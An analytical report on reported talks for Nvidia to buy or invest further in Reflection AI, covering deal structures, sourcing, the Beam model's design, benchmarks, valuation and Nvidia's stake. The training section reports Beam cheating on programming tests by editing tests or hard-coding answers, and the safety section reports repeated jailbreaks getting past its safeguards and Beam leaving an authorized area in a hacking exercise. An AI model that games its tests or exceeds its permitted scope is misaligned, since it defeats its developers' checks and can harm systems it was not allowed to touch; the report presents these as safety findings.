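# Nvidia's talks to acquire Reflection AI or expand its $800 million stake (October 2026)

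## The October 2026 reports, the two companies and what followed

On October 10, 2026 the Financial Times (FT), citing people with direct knowledge of the matter, reported that the American chip maker Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection AI, a US startup that develops AI models, or to invest more in it. Nvidia had already invested $800 million in Reflection, according to the FT. The newspaper described several possible kinds of deal, according to Reuters' same-day summary, *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). An agreement could come within weeks, but the talks could still fall apart. News searches on December 6, 2026 found no report of an agreement, a denial or an end to the talks.

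### The two companies

Nvidia designs the processors, called GPUs, on which AI developers train and run their models. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion, more than two and a half times the $25 billion valuation that Reflection's chief executive gave in April. Nvidia can therefore afford the company, and any obstacle to a purchase is probably not financial. Nvidia also develops its own AI models under the name Nemotron.

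Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former researchers at Google DeepMind, founded Reflection in March 2024. Laskin is chief executive, and Antonoglou is president and chief technology officer. The company is based in New York and began with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. Five days before the FT story, it released its first open-weight model, Beam. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, compares Reflection with Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, which released its first model in July.

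Nvidia was already a shareholder in Reflection and an indirect supplier to it before the reports of talks about a larger deal. Riley (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*, reports that Nvidia led a $2 billion funding round for Reflection in October 2025. Reflection then trained Beam on Nvidia systems that it rents from SpaceX under an agreement worth up to $6.3 billion.

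An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, and anyone may download them, run the model on their own machines and adapt it, within the terms of a license. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models online. Many articles call Reflection's models "open source", but strictly defined, that term also requires the code and enough information about the training data for others to build a similar model.

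Part of Reflection's appeal is that it is American. *A powerful new model from startup Reflection* (Olson, 2026) explains that the most powerful open-weight models come almost entirely from China, and that Western banks and the Pentagon are reluctant to use them for security reasons. The FT reported that the Trump administration hopes Reflection will become a rival to cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek, according to *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026).

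Buying Reflection could give Nvidia the people who made its models, its customer contracts and a say over what it publishes next. But Nvidia could not take back open weights that the public has already downloaded.

### The deals under discussion

In an outright purchase, Nvidia would buy all of Reflection's shares and take over the whole company, including its technology, contracts and debts. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to an outright purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download AI models, for $12.93 billion.

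In a license-and-hire deal, which the press calls an acqui-hire, the buyer pays to license a startup's technology and hires its key staff, while the startup's owners keep the company. Riley describes how the chip startup Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia in December 2025, in a deal reported at $20 billion. Groq's founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, moved to Nvidia with other senior executives, while Groq continued to run its cloud business independently. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia chose that structure to avoid antitrust review.

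Nvidia could also buy more shares in Reflection. Its present holding appears to be a minority stake, which is too small to control a company by itself. If Nvidia bought more, Reflection would stay legally independent, though perhaps less independent in practice. Nvidia might instead, or in addition, supply chips or computing power (compute). Compute is among the biggest costs for a developer of large models, so a promise of it can be worth as much as cash.

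These arrangements have very different consequences for Reflection's employees, other investors and customers. A headline about Nvidia being in talks "to buy Reflection or invest more" could describe any of them, so it would be a mistake to read it as news of a takeover with some details still open.

### How far the reports agree

Two newsrooms had sources of their own, the FT and Bloomberg. As Constantin, Reuters and Riley relayed them, the two accounts compare as follows.

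| | Financial Times | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | People with direct knowledge of the matter | One person familiar with the matter |
| Outright purchase | Among the options | Not among the options its source described |
| License-and-hire deal | Among the options | Not among the options its source described |
| Larger investment | Among the options | Among the options |
| Chips or computing power | Among the options | Among the options |
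| Stage of the talks | Early; could fall apart | Early; no terms agreed |
| Timing | Agreement possible in the coming weeks | No date |

Both newsrooms heard that Nvidia and Reflection were in early talks about a larger investment or more computing power, which makes this the best-supported part of the story. Only the FT reported a possible purchase or license-and-hire deal.

Bloomberg's narrower report is consistent with the FT's, since its source may have known about only one part of the negotiations. An investor or a supplier, for example, would hear most about the part that concerned them. But there is less support for an acquisition than for a larger stake. The two reports also may not be independent. Bloomberg's source could be one of the people who spoke to the FT, in which case the agreement between the reports would be weaker evidence than it seems.

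The way newspapers describe anonymous sources gives some indication of how close those sources were to the talks. A person with "direct knowledge" usually took part in the talks or saw the documents. "Familiar with the matter" is looser and can include an adviser or investor who heard about the talks from someone else. Several sources are better than one because a newspaper can compare their accounts.

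Even good sources of this kind can establish only that conversations took place and which ideas came up. They cannot show how seriously each side took each idea, or that a deal was likely, since the negotiators themselves may not have known that yet. Readers also cannot judge the sources' motives. People close to a negotiation sometimes talk to reporters to attract a rival bidder or to see how regulators react. There is no public evidence that this happened here, but it cannot be ruled out.

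The FT's account includes a legal prediction that a license-and-hire deal would spare Nvidia a long regulatory review. Summaries of the account differ on how likely this is. Reuters wrote that the structure was "potentially avoiding" such a review and Constantin that it "could" avoid one, whereas Riley wrote that, according to the FT, it "would likely" do so. The cautious wording is safer to rely on, particularly while the Justice Department is looking into the Groq deal.

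Most of the other coverage adds no evidence to the two original pieces of reporting on the talks. Reuters wrote on October 10 that it could not immediately verify the FT report, and Constantin, writing for The Next Web, also noted that the outlet had not verified it. These statements mean that the outlets had no confirmation of their own, not that they doubted the story. *輝達據報磋商收購Reflection AI或增加投資*, from the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報), lists the same options as the English-language summaries, as expected, since the outlets were all summarizing one story.

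### What the companies said

The news searches found no statement from Nvidia or Reflection confirming or denying the talks. Reuters published two versions of its story under the same headline, and they differ slightly on how the companies responded. In the version of Saturday, October 10, neither company had immediately responded to requests for comment, which Reuters had sent outside business hours. In the version that the Bangladeshi site bdnews24 carried on October 11, Reflection had declined to comment on the FT report, while Nvidia had still not immediately responded. The later version also omits the sentence saying that Reuters could not verify the story, but it doesn't indicate that Reuters had found confirmation, and it still attributes the central claims to the FT.

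Two other remarks from the same weeks concerned other matters, though they can be mistaken for responses to the talks. Olson reported on October 4, six days before the FT story appeared, that a Reflection spokesperson had declined to comment on the coming release of the company's model. An Nvidia spokesman was defending the Groq deal when he told the New York Times of "the American system working as designed."

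A refusal to comment shows that the question reached the company, but it is weak evidence either way about whether the talks were real, because many companies refuse to discuss deal rumors as a matter of policy. US securities law gives listed companies such as Nvidia a reason to do so. Since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Basic v. Levinson*, a company that falsely denies merger talks can be liable to its shareholders, whereas "no comment" generally counts as silence. A failure to respond on a Saturday is even weaker evidence. Because of that liability, an explicit denial from Nvidia would have been informative, and its absence slightly favors the FT's account.

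### From October to early December

Nvidia's quarterly results, published on November 17, more than five weeks after the FT story, were the first scheduled occasion on which news of a deal might have come out. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) summarizes the accompanying Form 8-K, the notice listed US companies use to tell investors about significant events. The summary includes the agreement to acquire Hugging Face but does not mention Reflection. The omission is weak evidence, because the summary is only five short points by a third party and companies have no general duty to disclose talks that have not produced an agreement. Still, Nvidia disclosed the Hugging Face agreement, and a signed agreement to buy Reflection at anything near its April valuation would have been about twice as large.

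The results were Nvidia's first since its founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive, a change that may matter more to the talks than the figures do. Open Magazine's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles To $115.8 Billion In Q3* describes his departure as a resignation. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is interim chief executive. Olson still called Huang chief executive in early October, so the handover happened sometime in the six weeks around the FT report.

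Huang had strongly supported Reflection's effort to build a leading open model, according to Wall Street Journal and The Information stories that Olson cites. An interim chief executive might hesitate over a large, legally risky acquisition, particularly one that her predecessor had favored. But Nvidia also has Nemotron and the agreement to buy Hugging Face, so its interest in open models does not depend on Huang alone. None of the coverage connects his departure with the Reflection talks, and any effect on them is a guess.

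The most recent item on the talks is a November 30 blog post, *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal* (Mark, 2026). Mark attributes to both the FT and Bloomberg a range of options from a larger investment to a full acquisition, and adds that nothing is confirmed. He does not separate the two outlets' reporting, although according to Constantin, Bloomberg's own source did not describe an acquisition. The post's latest source is a Bloomberg story republished on October 12. Everything in the post was already public seven weeks earlier, although its date makes the talks look current.

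The few searches made on December 6 could have missed a brief item. If they missed nothing important, eight weeks have passed without the agreement that the FT's sources thought possible in "the coming weeks". Those sources gave no deadline, so the lack of news does not show that they were wrong. The talks may be continuing, or they may have lapsed unreported.

The lack of news by early December makes a completed takeover or license-and-hire deal look unlikely, but Nvidia may have invested more or promised more computing power without the public knowing. Nvidia would very probably have announced a signed purchase of Reflection, and the departure of Reflection's founders for Nvidia would have been hard to hide. A larger minority stake in a private company can stay out of the news until the next funding round, and a private promise of chips can stay out of it for even longer.

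## What Reflection would bring: its model, its staff and its customers

Reflection's best-known product, Beam, is already free. The company unveiled the model on October 5, 2026, and let selected users try it, then published the weights on October 16, six days after the FT reported the talks. Since then anyone, including Nvidia, has been able to sell services based on Beam without paying Reflection. A buyer would be paying for other things, mainly the means and the people to make the next model. Beam still affects the price because it is the best public evidence of how well Reflection makes models.

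### How Beam works

Beam is a large language model for writing code, reasoning and agentic work, which means long tasks in which a model uses tools. It has 501 billion parameters, or weights, and uses about 23 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. According to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 49 of Beam's 52 layers each contain 256 small networks, the "experts". In each of those layers, a router scores the experts for the current token, picks eight and combines their outputs. The other 248 are not used for that token, though the router may pick them for the next one.

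The design reduces the computation needed to run Beam. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so Beam needs about 47 billion operations per token. If it used all 501 billion parameters for every token, it would need about a trillion, or 21 times as many.

All of Beam's experts have to stay loaded in memory because the router may select any of them at any moment. At the standard two bytes per parameter, the model's weights take up about a terabyte. Reflection also published versions compressed to roughly one byte and half a byte per parameter. In its tests, it ran these on as few as four GPUs, compared with eight for the full-size version.

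### How Reflection trained it

Beam first learned to predict the next token in text, a stage known as pretraining. This stage took under four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs and covered 23.8 trillion tokens, about 35% of them code and 24% science and mathematics. A shorter second stage added material on software engineering and increased the amount of text Beam can handle at once to a million tokens.

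Reflection then trained two specialist versions, one for agentic skill and one for safe behavior. It first trained each to imitate worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The agentic version made over 100 million attempts in four weeks on about 10,500 GB300 GPUs. Reflection believes this was one of the largest such runs by any developer of open models. Finally, it merged the two specialists into one model.

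During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the behavior in the better attempts more likely. The model therefore learns almost nothing from a task it always solves or always fails. The scoring also has to be reliable, since a model can pass a programming test by editing the test or hard-coding the expected answer. Reflection had a second AI model check the successful attempts and gave no credit for those it flagged as cheating. The company updated the checking rules during the training run as Beam found new ways to cheat.

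Some evidence suggests that the method teaches general skills. Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a stretch of training with no search or browsing tasks.

### Test results

Reflection compared Beam with seven other open-weight models. Nemotron 3 Ultra is Nvidia's own, Inkling comes from Thinking Machines Lab, and the other five are Chinese. These are some of the scores in *Beam Model Technical Report*, in percent:

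| Model | Parameters, total / active | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 501B / 23B | 80.1 | 43.3 | 81.6 | 36.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B / 55B | 56.4 | – | 70.7 | 26.7 |
| Inkling | 975B / 41B | 63.8 | – | 77.6 | 29.7 |
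| GLM-5.2 | 744B / 40B | 81.0 | 44.0 | – | 40.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 744B / 40B | 88.2 | 61.0 | – | 42.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2.4T / 95B | 86.6 | 51.0 | – | 43.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T / 104B | 88.3 | 68.0 | – | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 748B / 16B | 90.6 | 74.2 | – | 39.1 |

Reflection tested Beam at a high reasoning-effort setting (512), which lets the model write more before it answers. The dashes mark results that were "not reported", which suggests that Reflection took many of the rivals' scores from other publications. The settings may have differed there, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The report may also contain a copying error, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each have exactly the same score on SWE Atlas, another coding test, as on DeepSWE.

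The larger gaps are hard to explain away. Beam failed about 20% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, about twice as often as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which failed about 9%. The gap on DeepSWE is even wider. Beam is roughly level with GLM-5.2, but that model came out in July and Z.ai replaced it in August, as Forlini notes. The headline of Pogorelec (2026), *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, is a fair summary.

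The most relevant comparison for Nvidia is with its own model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. Beam is slightly smaller overall and uses less than half as many parameters per token, but it scores 24 points higher on Terminal-Bench and 11 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. Nemotron is slightly ahead on following instructions and on one test of reasoning over long documents. If the scores are accurate, Reflection's team achieved better coding-agent performance with Beam than Nvidia's team did with Nemotron 3 Ultra.

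Beam does worse in independent testing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one index. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Beam scores 18 on it, eleventh of the 12 open-weight models listed. On the same page, FutureSearch also puts Beam 16 points behind a leading score of 46, which would make its score 30. The two figures are inconsistent, but either one puts Beam far behind the best open model.

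### Fewer tokens per task

Reflection's main selling point is efficiency. It trained Beam with a length penalty that gave the shorter of two correct solutions a higher score. In an interview for *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), Antonoglou said that a model under a naive penalty "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up takes fewer tokens than working. He said the model can learn to be both brief and correct with a very large amount of reinforcement learning.

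The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Meta's open-weight model Muse Spark Open costs $4.25 per million output tokens at four providers, according to Marshall. If Meta's model writes 20,000 tokens to fix a bug, Beam writes 10,000, and a provider charges the same prices for both, the fix costs 8.5 cents with Meta's model and 4.25 cents with Beam. Providers also charge for the code that a model reads. If each model first reads 200,000 tokens at Meta's input price of $1.25 per million, both bills go up by 25 cents, and Beam's saving falls from 50% to about 13%. The token counts are invented because Meta has not published how many tokens its model uses per task, and the equal prices are an assumption because Reflection had set no price for Beam when the weights came out.

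Reflection says Beam uses three to four times less computation, but accounts differ on what it is compared with. In Constantin (2026), *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, the comparison is with GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests. Forlini reports that it is with open models from Western companies, and the technical report refers to "many models of its class". Constantin adds that Reflection called the figure approximate and not a measured cost.

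The claim about GLM-5.2 is at least plausible. Reflection estimates the computation per token from the active parameters, and GLM-5.2 has 1.7 times as many as Beam. To reach the claimed factor of three or four, Beam would have to finish tasks with roughly half as many tokens. Artificial Analysis, which has no stake in the claim, said early signs pointed to unusually good token efficiency for a model of Beam's level.

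The more serious gap is that Reflection's chart of scores against tokens leaves out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, although Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares favorably with it. DeepSeek's model uses only 16 billion active parameters when it writes, so it could write 46% more tokens than Beam without using more computation. It also scores much higher on both coding tests in the table. Until someone publishes token counts for the two models on the same tasks, a buyer should not assume that Beam is the cheapest open model for its quality.

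### Later releases

Beam had strong American competition before its weights were out. Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15 and called it the most capable US open-weight model to date. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion active. Reflection's technical report came out in November but does not include Muse Spark Open in its main comparisons. Marshall notes that neither model matches the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench.

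Beam has a looser license than Meta's model. Beam's Apache 2.0 terms allow almost any commercial use, whereas Meta requires products to display its model's name. Companies with over $20 million in revenue also need a separate agreement with Meta to sell access to its model.

In late October the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, The Next Web, October 2026). Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which it too presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Ergo on two coding tests. Beam's published comparison includes only the older Kimi K3. None of these reports compares the new models with Beam, so Beam's exact rank is unclear,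 but it is no longer one of only a few large Western open models.

### Safety tests

Beam's safety record matters to a buyer because users can train the refusals out of a model once they have its weights. Constantin reported that Reflection was still running its final safety tests when it unveiled Beam. The detailed results came with the technical report in November.

Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The rating means that Beam adds little to the dangers that comparable open models already pose, so a highly capable model can still receive it. On the text questions of a virology test, Beam scored 52%, while human experts scored 21%. On Reflection's own benchmark, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

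Two outside firms also tested the model. Irregular found that Beam succeeded at 43% to 60% of individual hacking tasks, depending on the category, but completed no full attack. Gray Swan used an automated system to attack Beam's safeguards. Most single attempts failed, but repeated attempts got past the safeguards in most scenarios, except in biology and chemistry, where they succeeded in fewer than half. In another Gray Swan test, Beam could finish a hacking exercise only by leaving the authorized area, and it did so in four of five runs.

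### Staff, products and customers

Laskin and Antonoglou worked at DeepMind on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and Gemini, according to Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*. Sequoia has invested in Reflection, but the founders' record is well known. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Both relied on reinforcement learning, the method to which Reflection devoted the most hardware when it trained Beam.

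FutureSearch puts the staff at around 230, up from roughly 60 in the fall of 2025, so most employees had been there for about a year or less. The technical report lists nearly the same number of contributors, so most of the company seems to have worked on Beam.

Reflection's earlier product, Asimov, answers engineers' questions about their company's software and cites the files, code changes or chat messages behind each answer. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, says it runs inside the customer's own cloud account under an annual license. Asimov ran on other companies' models, according to FutureSearch. It may have brought Reflection customers and experience, but it is not evidence that the company could train a large model.

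Laser, a newer product, uses AI agents to probe an organization's own systems for security holes. Reflection offers it only to vetted security teams, according to Dynamic Business' *Reflection AI launches autonomous penetration testing tool* (2026).

Reflection plans to make money by selling the expertise and tools that companies need to adapt its free models. TBPN Digest (2025), summarizing an interview with Laskin, compares this plan to that of Red Hat, which sold support and services for the free Linux operating system. Large companies want open models because closed ones cost too much or perform poorly on the companies' own unusual data. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) identifies Western organizations that avoid Chinese models as a natural market.

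Reflection's commitments from its impressive list of partners look weak. In May 2026 it agreed to supply models to the US Department of Energy, whose program covers 17 national laboratories, and to the Department of War for its classified networks. It also has a sales arrangement with the computer maker Dell and a plan for a large data center in South Korea with the retail group Shinsegae. FutureSearch describes all four as memoranda without a price. Reflection's large contracts with a known value are with SpaceX and Nebius, from which it buys computing power.

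### What is left to buy when the weights are free

In October 2025 Reflection planned to publish its models' weights but keep its datasets and full training systems to itself, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Leads $2 Billion Round for Reflection AI*. It has since published rather more than weights. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, lists code for adapting Beam, settings for running it efficiently, and a small "drafter" model that speeds it up by proposing several tokens at a time for Beam to check. Set against the technical report, the division looks like this:

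| Asset | Published | Apparently still private |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | Final weights in three formats; drafter model | The two specialist versions merged into Beam |
| Training code | Recipes for adapting the model; code for running it | The full systems for pretraining and reinforcement learning |
| Data | Proportions of the mix; filtering methods | The dataset itself, 13.7 trillion unique tokens |
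| Reinforcement-learning tasks | How Reflection made and checked them | Nearly one million tasks and the software that generates them |
| Next model | The fact that training has begun | Weights and test results |
| Staff knowledge | Methods that worked, in over 150 pages | Most of what failed, and the judgment that came from it |
| Contracts | Names of partners | Terms |

Owning Beam's weights would be worth almost nothing to a buyer. Their Apache license is free and irrevocable, so Nvidia would gain nothing by licensing them again. In a license-and-hire deal, the license would have to cover items in the right-hand column to be worth much.

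The timing of the talks supports the same conclusion. Reflection had announced on October 5 that it would publish Beam's weights that month, so anyone negotiating on October 10 knew the model would soon be free. A buyer who wanted exclusive control of Beam would have had to stop the release. Reflection released the weights within days, which suggests either that Nvidia did not want exclusive control or that the talks were not far enough along for it to matter.

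The training systems are probably worth more. When thousands of GPUs work on one job, failures are constant, and each can halt the rest. Reflection says its cluster recovered from 71 errors, with a median recovery time of eight minutes (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters*). Nvidia also trains large models and must have comparable software, so these systems would save it less work than they would a newcomer.

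The same is partly true of the data. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from outside suppliers who could presumably also sell to Nvidia. Reflection's contribution was to select the data, using software it wrote to extract text from web pages and quality filters it trained itself. A buyer would also have to check whether the suppliers' licenses allow transfer to a new owner.

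The reinforcement-learning tasks are harder to replace. Reflection gathered several million from public collections, outside vendors and its own software, then discarded most of them as too easy, too hard, faulty or open to cheating. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the vendors' tasks as good but expensive. The collection will lose value, though, because tasks that were hard for Beam will be too easy for a stronger model. The software that generates and checks new tasks should stay useful longer.

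Reflection used AI models to grade data and judge attempts throughout the training, but for most of that work the report identifies them only as "internally configured" models. Some developers restrict what others may do with their models' outputs, so Nvidia would want to know which models Reflection used and on what terms.

Much of the remaining value is in the staff. The report explains what Reflection did in enough detail for a well-funded competitor to copy a good deal of it, but the people who ran the experiments also know what went wrong and what to try next. A buyer cannot own them, however, and they can resign after any deal.

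In November Reflection said that it was training a larger open-weight model, which FutureSearch, citing The Information, expects in early 2027. The right to publish that model, delay it or keep it private may be the most valuable one an acquirer would get. No one outside the company knows how good the model will be.

For now, the contracts are the weakest part of what Reflection would bring, because it has yet to show that its partners will pay. A company can be worth a great deal when its main product is free, as IBM's purchase of Red Hat for $34 billion in 2019 showed, but Red Hat was taking in about $3 billion a year from subscriptions by then.

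## What Reflection is worth and what Nvidia's $800 million bought

Investors valued Reflection at $25 billion in the spring of 2026, about six months before it published its first large model. No later sale of shares by the company is known to have set a new price. Nvidia seems to have bought most or all of its stake earlier, when Reflection's shares were much cheaper.

### The funding rounds

A startup's valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. The pre-money valuation is the value assigned to the company just before an investment, and the post-money valuation adds the new cash. Investors who put in $2.5 billion at $25 billion pre-money get 2.5/27.5 of the company, or 9.1%. Everyone else's percentage shrinks by about an eleventh, which is called dilution.

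| Date | Round | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (announced) | Seed and Series A | $130 million | $545 million | Sequoia and Lightspeed (Series A leads), CRV, Reid Hoffman, Alexandr Wang and others |
| October 9, 2025 (announced) | Series B | $2 billion | $8 billion | Nvidia (lead), Sequoia, Lightspeed, DST, 1789 Capital, Citi, Eric Schmidt and others |
| By April 23, 2026 | Series C | $2.5 billion | $25 billion pre-money, $27.5 billion post-money | Reportedly JPMorgan, Sequoia, Lightspeed, B Capital and perhaps Nvidia |

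SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI lands $2B at $8B valuation to expand frontier AI infrastructure* (2025) gives the first two valuations and cites the New York Times for the $8 billion. The three rounds add up to $4.63 billion, which matches Sacra's total.

Reflection's Series B doubled in size while the company was raising it. Bloomberg Law's *1789 Said to Join Nvidia in Backing DeepSeek Rival Reflection AI* (2025) described a $1 billion round in mid-September, at a valuation of more than $4.5 billion. Nvidia was investing $500 million, while DST and 1789 Capital, a fund where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, were investing $100 million each. Three weeks later Reflection announced that it had completed a $2 billion round, according to WSGR, the law firm that advised it. The New York Times put the new valuation at $8 billion.

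Sources disagree about when the 2026 round closed. Sacra and FutureSearch date it to March, and the investment data site DefiLlama dates it to May 11. The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (mid-July 2026) gives the old $8 billion valuation and says Reflection was still in talks to raise the money.

The best evidence is a CNBC interview of April 23, 2026, in which Laskin confirmed that the round had closed at $25 billion pre-money, according to the headline on Reflection's news page. The March dates probably come from early reports of the fundraising, such as MEXC's *Reflection AI Seeks $25B Valuation* (2026), and the July article probably repeated one of them. The May date may be when Reflection issued the shares or filed the paperwork.

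### How much weight the $25 billion can bear

Reflection's price more than tripled in about six months, but most startups were becoming more expensive at the time. WSGR's *Entrepreneurs Report Q2 2026* (2026) found that over 95% of financings at Series B or later that quarter were priced higher than the company's previous round, the largest share since 2021. The amount Reflection raised was more unusual than its price increase. The median Series C that quarter was $79 million, according to postround's *Series C activity* (2026), and Reflection raised about a seventh of all the Series C money the newsletter counted.

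The investors were paying almost entirely for what Reflection might do later. Beam's two main training runs took about eight weeks in total, which would cost less than $300 million at the rent Reflection pays SpaceX. That excludes staff, data and failed experiments, but even the $4.63 billion Reflection has ever raised is less than a fifth of its $25 billion valuation. Reflection has about 230 employees, so the valuation comes to roughly $109 million per employee.

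Investors can now judge Reflection by Beam, which trails the best open models. DefiLlama estimated Reflection's value at $25.87 billion on November 23, about 6% below the post-money figure. Such estimates rely heavily on the last funding round, so this is weak evidence of what a buyer would pay. A price of $25 billion is a reasonable guess at where Reflection's side would start negotiating, but a poor guide to what the company would sell for if Nvidia were the only bidder.

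### When Nvidia put the money in

Nvidia probably invested the whole $800 million during the Series B, though perhaps at two prices. Particle.news put Nvidia's share of that round at about $800 million. The Information called that sum Nvidia's "initial investment" in July 2026, and the FT still gave it as the total in October, according to Constantin.

The evidence for two prices is circumstantial. Nasdaq Private Market's *Reflection.AI Stock* lists $794 million of Series B-1 shares and $1,206 million of Series B-2 shares, which add up to the announced $2 billion. Companies often create separate classes because investors in the same round paid different prices. Sacra's *Valuation & Funding History* of the AI search company Perplexity shows share prices from $49.23 to $69.54 in a single round with a headline valuation of $20 billion. Reflection's B-1 shares could be the ones it was selling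 in September at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, and its B-2 shares the ones it sold at $8 billion.

DefiLlama instead lists $1 billion of B-1 shares on October 2 and $1.21 billion of B-2 on December 4. That total exceeds the round Reflection announced, so Nasdaq Private Market's figures look more reliable. But if the December date is right, some of the money arrived two months after the announcement.

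Nvidia may also have invested in 2026. The newsletter postround lists it among the Series C investors, but could have carried over the names of earlier backers. If Nvidia invested a substantial amount then, either its total investment is now above $800 million or it put less than $800 million into the Series B.

### The size of the stake

If Nvidia spent all $800 million at a post-money valuation of $8 billion, it bought 10% of Reflection. The Series C diluted that to 9.1%, worth $2.5 billion at the Series C price, or about three times what Nvidia paid. To stay at 10%, Nvidia would have had to buy a tenth of the new shares, for $250 million.

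Nvidia's stake would be larger if it had invested in two stages. An initial $500 million at a post-money valuation of $4.5 billion would have bought 11.1%. The later sale of $1,206 million in B-2 shares would have diluted that to 9.4%, and Nvidia's other $300 million would have added 3.75%, for a total of 13.2%. The table compares these cases with others.

| Assumption | Stake after the Series B | Stake after the Series C | Value at the Series C price |
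|---|---|---|---|
| All $800 million at $8 billion post-money | 10.0% | 9.1% | $2.5 billion |
| $500 million at $4.5 billion, $300 million at $8 billion | 13.2% | 12.0% | $3.3 billion |
| All at $4.5 billion | 15.1% | 13.7% | $3.8 billion |
| All at $8 billion, if that was the pre-money figure | 8.0% | 7.3% | $2.0 billion |
| All at the 2026 price | none | 2.9% | $0.8 billion |

All five cases assume that Nvidia has sold none of its Reflection shares and that Reflection has issued no other shares. New shares for employees, for example, would reduce every figure a little.

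Nvidia's stake is most likely 9% to 12%. The last case conflicts with reports that Nvidia led the 2025 round. The third would fit the size of the B-1 class, which at $794 million almost exactly matches Nvidia's investment, but Bloomberg's sources said that other funds were also buying at the September price. Reflection's certificate of incorporation, which a US company files with the state where it incorporates, would probably show which case is correct, because these certificates usually give the original price of each class of preferred shares.

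Nvidia does not own enough of Reflection in any of these cases to control it by votes alone. Nasdaq Private Market lists two outside board members, the venture capitalists Max Gazor and Stephanie Zhan, and nobody from Nvidia, although the list may be incomplete. Reflection's voting terms are not public. If major decisions need separate approval from Series B shareholders, Nvidia could have more influence than its overall stake alone would give it, because it supplied about 40% of that round.

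### Why the paper value is unreliable

Nvidia's stake may not be worth its percentage of $27.5 billion, because shares in a venture-backed company usually aren't all equally valuable. Investors normally buy preferred shares, which carry a liquidation preference. If someone buys the company, the holders can either take back what they paid before founders and employees receive anything, or convert to ordinary shares and take their percentage of the price. They choose whichever pays more.

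The figures below for Nvidia's proceeds from a sale of Reflection assume that investors have the most common terms, under which they have a right to their money back once and no investor is paid before another. They also assume that Nvidia bought all its shares at the $8 billion valuation.

| Sale price of Reflection | 9.1% of the price | What Nvidia would receive |
|---|---|---|
| $27.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
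| $15 billion | $1.36 billion | $1.25 billion |
| $5 billion | $0.45 billion | $0.8 billion |

If Reflection sold for $15 billion, the Series C investors would take back their $2.5 billion, since their 9.1% share of the price would be only about $1.4 billion. Nvidia would convert its preferred shares to common stock and get a tenth of the remaining $12.5 billion, or $1.25 billion. At $5 billion, Nvidia would do better to take back its $800 million. The Series B and C investors would receive $4.5 billion together, leaving $500 million for the founders, employees and earliest investors, who own about 68% of the shares.

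So a price far below the last valuation could suit the investors but be very bad for the staff. Since the main purpose of the deal is to get the staff, Nvidia would probably have to pay them separately to stay. The actual terms could also be more uneven than in this example, because late investors sometimes agree to a high headline valuation in exchange for the right to collect before everyone else, or to collect more than they put in.

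### The computing contracts

Reflection's largest known commitments are two contracts to rent Nvidia chips. It pays SpaceX $150 million a month from July 1, 2026 through 2029 under terms the startup announced, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026). That comes to $6.3 billion over 42 months.

Reflection is committed to paying much less than that. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months. If the earliest possible notice was on October 1, Reflection had to pay for about six months, or $900 million, a seventh of the headline figure. Since then, it has been committed only to the next 90 days at any time, or about $450 million.

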